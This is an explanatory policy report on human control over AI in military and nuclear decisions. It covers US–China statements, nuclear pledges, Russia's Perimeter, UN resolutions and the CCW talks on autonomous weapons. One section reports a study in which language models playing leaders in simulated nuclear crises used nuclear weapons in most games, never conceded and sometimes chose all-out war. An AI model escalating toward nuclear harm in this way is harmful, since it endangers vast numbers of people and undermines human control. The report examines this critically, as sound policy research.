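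Bessent said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The commander has complied with this, because he launched the operation himself. Bessent also said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Whether the commander has complied with this is less clear, because it depends on whether the action is the whole operation or the attack on each ship. Bessent's broadest version was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". If choosing a ship to sink is a military decision, the commander has broken the agreement 500 times. Even this version assumes that the AI makes the decision and doesn't specify how a human should be involved.

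A ban on autonomous weapons would have to define what counts as human control. On the narrowest reading, the Shenzhen agreement would permit nearly every existing autonomous weapon, because a person normally switches the weapon on.

Nobody has said whether "major" refers to the size of an operation or to its consequences. A flight by a single patrol drone is a minor operation, but it may start a war if the drone sinks a coastguard ship near Taiwan. The agreement would be most useful for small incidents like this, in which software could draw two governments into a fight that neither chose, but "major" seems to exclude them.

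A nuclear strike would count as major on any reading, so the Shenzhen formula covers nuclear as well as conventional weapons. But it requires only that a human be "involved", which is weaker than the "human control" in the Lima statement. Replacing the Lima wording with the Shenzhen wording would weaken the commitment on nuclear weapons.

**Successor governments.** Biden, who made the Lima commitment with Xi, left office in January 2025, while Xi is still in power. The commitment is political, so it does not bind Trump, but he is free to treat it as American policy. The Shenzhen agreement is even more fragile because there may be no agreed text for a later president to uphold or renounce.

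### What evidence would show a breach

The United States or China would break the Lima commitment by building a system that can send a valid launch order without a person. The clearest evidence would be the system's design documents and software, the written launch procedures, or testimony from an officer who had worked on the system. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines in port, but the images can't show who or what has authority to give the order.

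Intercepted signals might help a little. If a launch order went out during an exercise only a second or two after a simulated attack, an analyst might suspect that no human had approved it. But the exercise might have tested only how fast the network passes on an order that somebody had already approved.

A spy or a hacker could find better evidence. The government that obtained it could not use it in a public accusation without publishing it, which might expose the source. The accused government could also call the documents forgeries. Neither the Lima statement nor the Shenzhen agreement would give the accuser a right to investigate further.

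It is also hard even to imagine a breach of the narrowest version of the Shenzhen agreement, because hundreds of drones or missiles do not leave their bases without people who arm them and give orders. The most plausible breach would be an automatic counterattack, such as a network of coastal missiles that fires at an enemy fleet by itself once the network comes under attack. The enemy would see the missiles coming and could measure how quickly they followed its attack, but it would have trouble proving that no officer had pressed a button in between. After the first salvo, fighting would also be more urgent than gathering proof.

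China could probably learn more about an American breach than the United States could about a Chinese one. The Pentagon publishes its directive on autonomous weapons, Congress holds public hearings on military programmes, and American journalists report leaks. The Chinese military publishes far less. China's advantage would not extend to the most secret parts of nuclear command and control, which both countries hide.

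### Cheap talk or the beginning of a norm?

In game theory, "cheap talk" is a message that requires no sacrifice from the sender and doesn't bind the sender to anything. The Lima statement fits this description quite well, because neither government wanted a computer to start a nuclear war and so neither gave anything up by agreeing. A government that secretly planned to automate its launch system could have agreed to the same sentence, so a rival can learn little from it about the other's plans.

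A non-binding statement can still be useful when both sides want the same result. American and Chinese planners may each prefer not to automate their launch systems but fear that the other country will do so to gain a few minutes. Reassurance would remove that reason to automate, but only if the planners believe it, and suspicious planners will want more than a summit statement.

A public promise can also make some excuses harder to use. If a drone attacks a foreign ship without orders, the obvious way to calm the situation is to blame the software. But a government that had clearly promised to keep a human involved in every attack would then be admitting that it broke its word. It would therefore have a reason to prevent such accidents, even without inspectors. The word "major" keeps Bessent's account from going that far, but a clearer version could.

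The other argument for the statements is that they lead to working-level talks. Wu reported that some experts saw the September agreements as important because working groups could stop problems from escalating. The Geneva talks came before the Lima statement and may have helped to produce it, but the statement did not lead to a lasting series of talks. When the two trade teams discussed AI in September 2026, 22 months after Lima, China's commerce ministry called it the two sides' first dialogue on the subject.

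The September summit did more than Lima to set up regular contact, producing a named dialogue, a channel and a date. But the dialogue's subject has moved towards the safety of commercial AI models. In Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That may well be a better use of the dialogue. Progress on release requirements could build some trust, but neither country would learn from it who chooses the targets of the other's drones.

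The Lima statement deserves more weight than the Shenzhen agreement, although it is older and much narrower, because both governments published it. An official in either country who opposes an automated launch system can quote it to colleagues. The only record of the Shenzhen agreement is an American television interview, which a Chinese official can't use in the same way.

Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If both governments then publish the same sentence on military operations, it will be clear that China accepts the commitment Bessent described.

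## Nuclear powers' pledges and where AI enters a launch decision

AI could play a part in each step of a nuclear launch. The Lima statement by the United States and China covers only the decision itself. The United States, Britain and France made a broader pledge in 2022, to maintain human control and involvement in the actions that inform the decision and carry it out. None of these pledges keeps AI out of the process altogether or gives outsiders a way to check compliance.

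### Thirty minutes from launch to impact

A missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. The American president would have perhaps ten of those minutes to decide on a response, because missiles in American silos must be launched before the attack destroys them. The times below are rough public estimates that differ by a few minutes.

| Minutes after launch | Step | What happens | What AI could do |
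|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Detection | Infrared satellites pick up the heat of the rocket engines | Separate rockets from fires, sunlight and other sources of heat |
| 2–5 | Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading | Combine satellite and radar data into one estimate |
| 5–10 | Options | Commanders join an emergency call and brief the president | Predict the enemy's next move and rank the possible responses |
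| 10–20 | Authorisation | The president chooses an option or waits, and proves their identity with a code | Give the order |
| 20–25 | Transmission | The order reaches the missile crews, who check it and launch | Route the order around damaged links, or launch without a crew |
| About 30 | Impact | The first warheads explode | |

The deadline applies to missiles in silos. Submarines at sea would survive the attack, so a president willing to rely on them could wait for proof. But a missile from an enemy submarine near the American coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, leaving a minute or two for most of these steps.

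The pledges permit AI in detection. The 2022 pledge requires human involvement in anything "critical to informing" a launch decision, and an officer who watches the warning screen probably satisfies it. But the detection software may already have discarded signals it classified as sunlight. If one of them came from a missile, the officer would not know there was anything to check.

In the assessment step, the 2022 pledge would forbid a system from sending its conclusion straight to the president, but would allow it if an officer first approved the conclusion, even in ten seconds. The pledge would also allow software to write the list of options if a staff officer read it out, and a president with ten minutes to decide is unlikely to ask for an option that isn't on the list.

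The pledges overlap only at authorisation, where both the 2022 pledge and the Lima statement forbid a machine to give the launch order. At the transmission stage, the 2022 pledge and a 2024 American law would both forbid a system that fired the silo missiles without a crew. They would allow software that only finds a working radio link for the president's order.

### Petrov's false alarm and automation bias

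On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from new early-warning satellites. The system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more, with high confidence. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He had no authority to launch missiles, but the people who did would have relied on his report.

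Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He expected a real attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, not five. Ground radar had not picked anything up, and he did not fully trust the new satellite system. Even so, he later put the odds that the alarm was real at about 50-50. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the alarm.

Four years earlier, in November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the American warning computers. They displayed a massive Soviet attack, so the number of missiles gave officers no reason to doubt the warning. Officers recognised the mistake within minutes because the satellites and radars showed no attack. In both cases people could check the computer's warning against a separate source. If software merges the data from every sensor into a single estimate, officers can't make that comparison unless they can still see each sensor's data.

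Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. It gets worse when people are short of time and when the machine is usually right. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

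RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore research school, notes that a model's recommendation can look more objective than a human judgment, so operators under pressure may rely on it too much. It also stresses that there is little data to train such a model. Nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to use tests, exercises and simulations. An officer in Petrov's position might face a system that had been right thousands of times, but never about an actual attack. Its record would be a good reason to trust it on an ordinary day, but not in the first real crisis.

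AI could also have prevented the 1983 alarm, since recognising reflections in satellite images is the sort of task it does well. It could likewise shorten or lengthen the time leaders have to decide. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports that the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto warned that fast AI systems could leave people less time to deliberate and calm a crisis. But if software finished the assessment two minutes sooner, the president could have two more minutes to think, though the military might use that time to launch faster instead.

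### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Governments do not publish the advice they get from software, so the options step is hard to study directly. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) instead had three commercial language models play national leaders in a nuclear crisis: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

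On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both players moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them only as verbal descriptions. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised act. The opponent saw the action but could not tell that the model had not chosen it.

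| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of strategic nuclear strikes | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 14% figure for GPT-5.2 represents two games. According to the paper's main text, the model chose a lesser but still extreme action in both, and the accident rule then caused all-out war. According to some footnotes, however, the model chose all-out war itself. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike.

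Two results bear on a launch decision. First, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Second, no model ever made a concession, even when it was losing, although eight of the available actions were concessions, from a minimal one to surrender. The mildest action the models chose was a return to the starting position, in about 7% of their choices.

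The models also misjudged each other. In two games with deadlines, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 tended not to follow through on its threats, predicted that it would hold back again, and was then destroyed.

If a model like these drafted a president's options, the list might well include nuclear strikes and leave out a compromise. However, the models played leaders, not advisers, and no human could overrule them. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, which may have made concessions look pointless. The sample is also small, so one game changes a model's percentage by about seven points.

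Payne had no human players for comparison. He cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, but that study used older models and a different exercise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since Payne's games, and those might behave better or worse. Payne's results are a reason to test any model before it advises on nuclear options, but they are not evidence about the systems that nuclear powers use.

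### What the nuclear powers have promised

The United States, Britain and France made their pledge in July 2022, in a paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The 1968 treaty recognises five nuclear powers (those three, Russia and China) and bars its other parties from acquiring nuclear weapons. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) repeated the pledge at the United Nations on behalf of all three. The three states promised "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump was president by the time of the 2025 statement, so the pledge has survived a change of government in Washington.

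The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 used nearly the same words and applied them to decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. Including "terminate" matters because a war that a human started could continue on automatic orders if communications failed.

Congress put part of the principle into law. The defence act for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three safeguards:

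- the functioning of the weapons
- the validation of messages from those in command
- "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions

A later president cannot drop this policy without Congress, so it is more durable than a summit statement. But it sets no penalty and does not cover early warning, where a false alarm would begin. A "positive human action" may also be no more than an officer turning a key, and that officer cannot know whether the warning behind the order was correct.

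The United States also tried to spread the 2022 pledge. In February 2023 it published a draft of its Political Declaration on military AI, a set of non-binding principles that other countries could endorse. Under the draft, all endorsing countries would maintain human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. This clause used almost the same words as the 2022 pledge and would have extended it to other nuclear powers that joined. The November 2023 version omitted the clause, though the United States kept its own pledge. One plausible reason for the omission is that most of the countries the United States hoped to attract have no nuclear weapons.

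Outside the treaty's five recognised powers, India has come closest to a pledge. Its delegate told a UN committee in November 2025 that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans", according to the UN transcript, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). North Korea's law, by contrast, has provided since 2022 that a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system. This may only mean that officers have standing orders to fire, but the law does not guarantee that a person will decide at the time.

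### Russia and Perimeter

Russia did not join the 2022 pledge and appears to have made no similar promise about AI. Under its published nuclear doctrine, the president decides on the use of nuclear weapons. Russia also has the best-known automated system for nuclear retaliation, Perimeter, which Western writers call the "Dead Hand".

Perimeter entered service in 1985. Most public knowledge of it comes from former Soviet officers and engineers who described it after the Cold War, and their accounts run roughly as follows:

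1. In a crisis, the country's leaders switch the system on.
2. Its sensors look for the light, shock waves and radiation of nuclear explosions on home territory.
3. If they detect explosions and the links to the military leadership are dead, the system passes the authority to launch to a few officers in a deep bunker.
4. If those officers decide to fire, special rockets take off and broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles.

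On this account a human still makes the final decision, so Perimeter would probably comply even with the 2022 pledge. But the officers would have little information beyond the system's own report that their country was under nuclear attack and their leaders were silent. Russia could also remove the officers without any outwardly visible change.

The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. It is not publicly known how far Russia has modernised it or whether it now uses AI. In July 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the "Dead Hand" during an online quarrel with Trump, who then announced that he was moving two nuclear submarines.

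Perimeter might have made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who is sure of retaliation can wait to find out whether a warning is false instead of launching at once for fear that a first strike will destroy the chain of command. But it also introduced the risk that the system itself would fail. Experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited by Payne, suggests that automation may also make nuclear threats more credible because humans have less control over them. If so, a nuclear power may benefit from leaving its rivals unsure how much it has automated.

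### The UN resolution and the conferences of 2026

In 2025 Mexico proposed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, describes it as the General Assembly's first attempt to address these risks. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025). In it the Assembly demands human control and oversight over nuclear command and control systems, including those that use AI. It also urges the nuclear powers to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to report voluntarily on how they implement those policies.

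The resolution is not binding. Mexico's delegate assured the committee that the resolution proposed no new mechanism or process (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025).

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United Nations lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

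The objectors gave different reasons:

- **The United States, Britain and France** complained that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. In the next sentence of their joint statement, they repeated their own pledge on human control.
- **Russia** called it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear powers had done so, according to RSIS.
- **India** said that states still lacked a common understanding of the concepts, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology.
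- **Pakistan** argued that the text ignored nuclear risks from AI outside command and control, as well as differences in how nuclear powers run their systems and what they disclose.

The complaint about benefits had some basis, since the resolution mentions the opportunities of AI for disarmament and its verification, but not for preventing a false alarm. Switzerland, which voted in favour, also thought the text could have better shown how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

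Even a better paragraph on benefits would probably not have won over the United States. Klare reports that it opposed a broader resolution on military AI in the same committee, after supporting a similar one in 2024, and warned of a "global governance regime". Egypt, which supported Mexico's resolution, regretted that the text had become much less ambitious during the consultations and that the nuclear powers had rejected it anyway. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers wanted to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create.

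The resolution put the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, which began in September 2026. Mexico could therefore propose a stronger text there, but the resolution did not commit any state to support one.

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty held their review conference in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. An American official told the conference that Washington had given the other recognised nuclear powers detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that diplomats could not confirm that a written proposal existed. Nine days before the conference ended, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) mentioned reports of an emerging consensus. Such reports are weak evidence of the outcome, because a single country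 can block the final document, as Russia did in 2022. It is unclear whether the conference agreed on anything about AI.

In the most recent appeal, on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. They made the appeal at their first review conference, which all nine of those countries boycotted, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

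### Why outsiders can't inspect these systems

To confirm human control, an inspector would have to see how a launch order travels from the leader to the missiles and where a person has to act. An enemy could use the same information to choose which bunkers and radio links to destroy first. If the inspector also examined the warning software, the enemy might learn which signals the software ignores and disguise an attack to resemble them. RSIS describes a related danger, in which an enemy corrupts the training data so that the system overlooks particular threats. Knowing what the data looked like would make this easier.

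Requiring human authorisation for a nuclear launch creates a weakness. If only a few people can give it, an enemy may be able to prevent retaliation by killing them first. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared such an attack. A government that proved its missiles could not be launched without these people would also show an enemy which people to target.

An inspection would also give only limited assurance, because the government could change the software the day after the inspectors left or keep an automatic trigger in a bunker they never saw.

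### What modest measures could still show

Published doctrine is the cheapest of the measures that remain. The Assembly asked for policies that put human control into practice as well as affirming it, and a government could do this without revealing a location or a radio frequency. It could publish rules such as these:

- No warning reaches the leader until officers have compared two different kinds of sensor.
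- Officers can always see the data that the software filtered out.
- No software can produce a valid launch order by itself.

A rival state could not check compliance with these rules, but legislators with access to classified information could, at least in a democracy. An officer who saw a violation could cite a specific rule. Violations of a general pledge of "human control" would be much harder for them to identify.

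Exchanges between experts could test whether two governments mean the same thing. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) proposed that American and Chinese experts work out how to implement human control over nuclear weapons in practice. They could discuss an imaginary warning system and mark the point at which each government would consider that a human had lost control. Chatham House suggested that either country share its analysis of a specific military system's risks and let the other comment on or correct it. Experts can lie about their own systems in such meetings, but keeping up a false technical account through months of questions is harder than signing a false sentence. An honest misunderstanding would probably come out early.

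Agreed definitions would make the existing pledges more useful. The United States, Britain and France could start by deciding whether "critical to informing" includes software that filters satellite data before an officer sees it. If it does, they would have to keep a person with the access and time to look at the unfiltered data.

The reach of a ban also depends on how it defines "AI". RSIS uses the term for systems trained on large datasets, not those that follow pre-programmed rules. Perimeter, as its builders described it, follows rules from the 1980s, so a ban on AI in this sense would not cover it. A text that does not mention AI, like the Lima statement, would avoid this problem.

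Russia objected to the UN resolution because it wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the subject first, which leaves room for such a text. Four of the five recognised nuclear powers have promised human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. If officers in the Perimeter bunker do make the final decision, Russia would give up little by making the same promise.

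## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

Unlike AI in nuclear launch decisions, autonomous weapons have a regular forum, the Geneva talks under the CCW. In September 2026 the parties to the CCW agreed on a detailed text for the first time. In November they gave themselves two years to turn it into an "instrument", without deciding whether the instrument will be legally binding. The text mostly concerns how armies use autonomous weapons, and it does not provide for international inspections.

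### How the CCW makes rules

The CCW is a framework treaty from 1980. Its parties add protocols to it, each on one kind of weapon, and each state chooses which to join. One protocol bans blinding lasers. The most recent, from 2003, deals with explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells.

A new protocol has to pass four stages:

1. The parties agree on a mandate, which sets out what a group of experts may negotiate and for how long.
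2. The experts agree on a draft.
3. The parties adopt the draft at one of their conferences.
4. Each state decides whether to ratify it.

The first three stages require consensus. The chair asks whether anyone objects, and a single objection from any of the 128 parties blocks the decision. A government seldom has to object openly, because it can tell the chair which words it won't accept, and the chair may remove those words to save the rest. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, notes that this practice tends to produce only what every party will accept, or nothing at all.

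Article 8 of the convention offers a partial way around a blocked mandate. If a majority of the parties want a conference on a new protocol, the UN has to convene one. But that conference would have to adopt the protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus, so an opponent could probably still block the protocol there.

The veto is also a large part of the CCW's appeal to the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. All five are parties, and they would be much less willing to discuss their weapons in a forum where other states could outvote them.

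### From informal meetings to a draft

The parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. Under the principles, international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and peaceful uses of the technology should not be hampered. The principles do not ban any weapons or explain how much control humans must have.

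A push for treaty negotiations failed at the 2021 review conference, where the United States, Russia and India were among the sceptics. In 2023 the parties compromised by asking the group to draft elements of an instrument while leaving open whether it would be legally binding.

The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as the talks went on. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that this draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, Automated Decision Research reported. During one week of talks in March 2026, the number of countries holding this position rose from over 40 to over 70, partly because a group of African states joined, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The chair said that month that states would realistically miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding agreement,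 ThePrint reported.

### What the September text covers

The group finished its work on the evening of Friday 4 September 2026, or possibly after midnight. That afternoon, In den Bosch had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, dates the agreement to Saturday.

The group's definition depends on what a weapon is "capable of" doing without an operator's intervention. Before the group adopted it, In den Bosch gave his reading of it, which is in that day's United Nations transcript. He explained that the group had considered and rejected wording based on a weapon's purpose or main function. "Capable" also applies to the reference to loss of life, so a drone that destroys an empty radar truck would still meet the definition if it could have killed someone.

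In den Bosch also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets". If the people planning an attack choose a particular enemy formation, a weapon that attacks that formation does not count as autonomous on this ground. If they only specify a category, such as tanks, and the weapon decides which objects belong to that category, the weapon does count. The exception doesn't settle the case of the tank formation that scatters before the drone swarm arrives. It also makes the classification depend partly on what people decided before an attack, which an inspector can't learn by examining the drone.

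The definition covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a weather station whose data a missile battery does not need. In den Bosch thought the new wording meant the same thing. In EJIL:Talk!, Sari doubts this, because in a modern network one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and a third unit may fire, and all three may change from one attack to the next. On a literal reading, a radar could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can send data to one, and an inspector would then have no fixed object to inspect.

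**Prohibitions and restrictions.** ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July draft in detail, and In den Bosch's later summary shows that its structure survived. The main elements of the July draft were:

- a ban on using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as international humanitarian law requires
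- a requirement of human judgement and control, with four specific measures for putting it into practice
- testing in realistic and varied conditions
- requirements that the weapon be predictable and reliable, and that people can trace and explain how it works

The final text also deals with legal reviews of new weapons and with responsibility for attacks.

The negotiators weakened the draft in its last days. In den Bosch removed a paragraph that covered manufacturing, among other things. He explained in the transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026) that some delegations rejected the paragraph's use of "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but he feared that "should" would water down existing obligations. Austria said afterwards that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of practical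 guidance on human control, so the final provisions on control are probably weaker than the July ones.

The remaining ban adds little to existing law, which already forbids attacks that cannot be directed at a military target or whose effects cannot be limited. The ICRC's proposals to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people and to allow only targets that are military by nature would have gone further. A bus may carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, and a weapon with the bus in its target profile would not distinguish between the two. Earlier drafts contained the limit on targets, but negotiators had dropped it by July.

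The text has no legal force of its own. Türkiye accepted it on the understanding that even its "must" clauses only reflect obligations a state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that requires its parties to review new weapons, and it maintained that such reviews depend on each state's own obligations.

**Verification.** In den Bosch's summary of the text mentions no inspections, mandatory reports or international body. The French delegate listed "verification measures" among the text's contents, but was probably referring to the reviews and tests that each state carries out on its own weapons. Türkiye stated for the record that nobody should read the report "as requiring the sharing of proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets".

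The traceability requirement could still become useful, because an army that has to trace how its weapon came to attack a target must keep some record of the attack, and a later agreement could give outsiders access to that record. Two of the governments most sceptical of a treaty also suggested voluntary exchanges between states, though these would not detect violations. In September the United States proposed that states share information on how they apply the law to autonomous weapons, and India wanted a forum to discuss how states put the agreed elements into practice.

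### The Seventh Review Conference

The experts recommended that the review conference in November endorse their text and decide by consensus how to continue. A week after the experts finished, diplomats met to prepare for the conference, and their statements appear in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia wanted a new mandate under which the group would "remain a forum for discussions". Austria replied, in effect, that more discussions would solve nothing and that the text should now be the basis for negotiating a protocol. Panama proposed limiting the group's meetings to five days if it was only going to repeat earlier discussions.

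Four plans for the group's future followed in quick succession.

| Plan | Time allowed | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states, October | 25 days in 2027 | A draft protocol in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer, 23 October | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| United States, 4 November | Five more years | A non-binding instrument |
| Adopted on 21 November | 2027 and 2028 | An instrument, with its legal force undecided |

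Jurist reported that the seven states were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the conference's committee on autonomous weapons, kept their aim of a protocol but allowed an extra year, which gave negotiators 30 days instead of 25. Keeping that aim in his plan was important because a CCW protocol binds the states that ratify it.

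The United States objected to that commitment. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) summarises a working paper in which the United States argued for voluntary rules. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Neither country needed to win a vote to block the proposal.

The conference opened on 16 November and was due to end on Friday the 20th, but negotiations ran through the night into the early hours of Saturday. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss government's announcement that states had agreed to "begin drafting an instrument aimed at regulating the use" of these weapons. According to Jurist, the group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

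The outcome kept Schialer's timetable but not his protocol. It was some gain for the treaty's supporters, because the experts must now draft an instrument instead of listing elements of one, and they have two years instead of the five the United States wanted. The United States and Russia can still veto making the instrument legally binding. Because the experts work by consensus, either country can block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028, and can block the protocol itself when the parties decide on it.

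The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the mandate a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for a binding treaty. Both descriptions are fair, since the mandate is the strongest that the parties have agreed on for autonomous weapons, but nothing in it makes a ban more likely to pass if a party objects.

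### How many states support a treaty?

Reports of the conference give very different numbers of supporters because they count different things.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 76 | States in favour of moving to negotiations, September 2026 |
| 98 | States that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, at the midpoint of the November conference |
| 130 | Countries that support a binding instrument, including some outside the CCW |
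| 163 | Votes in a UN committee for negotiations on "an instrument", October 2026 |

The count of 76 comes from Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Of those states, 70 are parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. The count of 98 comes from *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups that also supplied the figure of 130. That figure must include countries outside the CCW, since the convention has fewer than 130 parties and some of them oppose a treaty. A headline about "over 100" supporters could refer to the 130 countries or to the UN vote.

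On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, as Løvold reports. Of the counts of support for a treaty, this one is the largest but also the weakest evidence, because the resolution did not specify that the instrument should be binding. A government that wants only guidelines could therefore vote for it.

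The committee had passed a milder resolution in November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. It asked the experts to complete their text with a view to future negotiations. The full Assembly adopted it that December by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. Support in committee was slightly wider for the later, stronger request. The United States had voted for similar resolutions in 2023 and 2024 but opposed the 2025 one. None of these votes binds the CCW.

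### The arguments of the main participants

The United States has made the most developed case against a treaty. It argues that states can adopt and update voluntary rules faster than binding ones, and that a treaty would create one set of rules for countries that ratify it and another for everyone else. It also says that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians.

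The argument about civilians may well be right for some weapons, such as one that recognises a radar more reliably than a tired operator does. But a treaty could allow such a weapon and still ban those whose effects nobody can predict. The argument about speed is weaker, because the parties took more than a decade to agree on even a non-binding text. This suggests that their disagreements would have slowed them down whatever the text's legal form.

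American diplomats also had a good objection to "human control" as a legal standard. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, they pointed out in 2025 that the law of armed conflict does not contain the term and that states interpret it differently. They wanted specific measures instead. The September text connects "control and human judgment" to such measures, and the American delegate praised those paragraphs as a critical advance. The disagreement about substance is therefore narrower than the one about legal force.

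**Russia** told the preparatory meeting that existing law applies fully to weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It agrees that humans should control these weapons but wants each state to choose the form of control. This has some merit, since a ship's missile defence and a loitering drone need different kinds of supervision. However, other states cannot show that a state has violated a standard it sets for itself.

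**China** did not vote against the 2026 resolution, and it said it supported the "continuous development of rules" in the CCW. It has long proposed banning only "unacceptable" weapons, which it defines very narrowly. In a 2018 paper it listed five characteristics of such weapons, including complete autonomy, no way to stop the weapon once it is running, and the ability to learn in unexpected ways. Rivals might accept such a narrow ban, but it would prohibit almost nothing that armies are likely to buy, because hardly any general would want a weapon that nobody can stop.

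**India** supports further deliberation in the CCW and endorsement of the September text. It worries that rules could stigmatise a useful technology and hold back legitimate research, and it stresses that states "inhabit different security realities". India has two nuclear-armed neighbours, so it has reason to be cautious about giving up weapons that they might keep. But a rule on how armies select targets need not restrict civilian research, and India's security concern would be as much a reason to make a treaty verifiable as to avoid one.

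**Israel** voted against the resolution and, according to campaigners, is one of about a dozen states that oppose a binding treaty. It has argued in Geneva that machines may sometimes follow the laws of war more accurately than frightened or exhausted soldiers, and that states should judge each system in its context. The claim about accuracy is plausible for narrow tasks, but outsiders would need test results to know where it is true, and a voluntary system gives them no right to see them.

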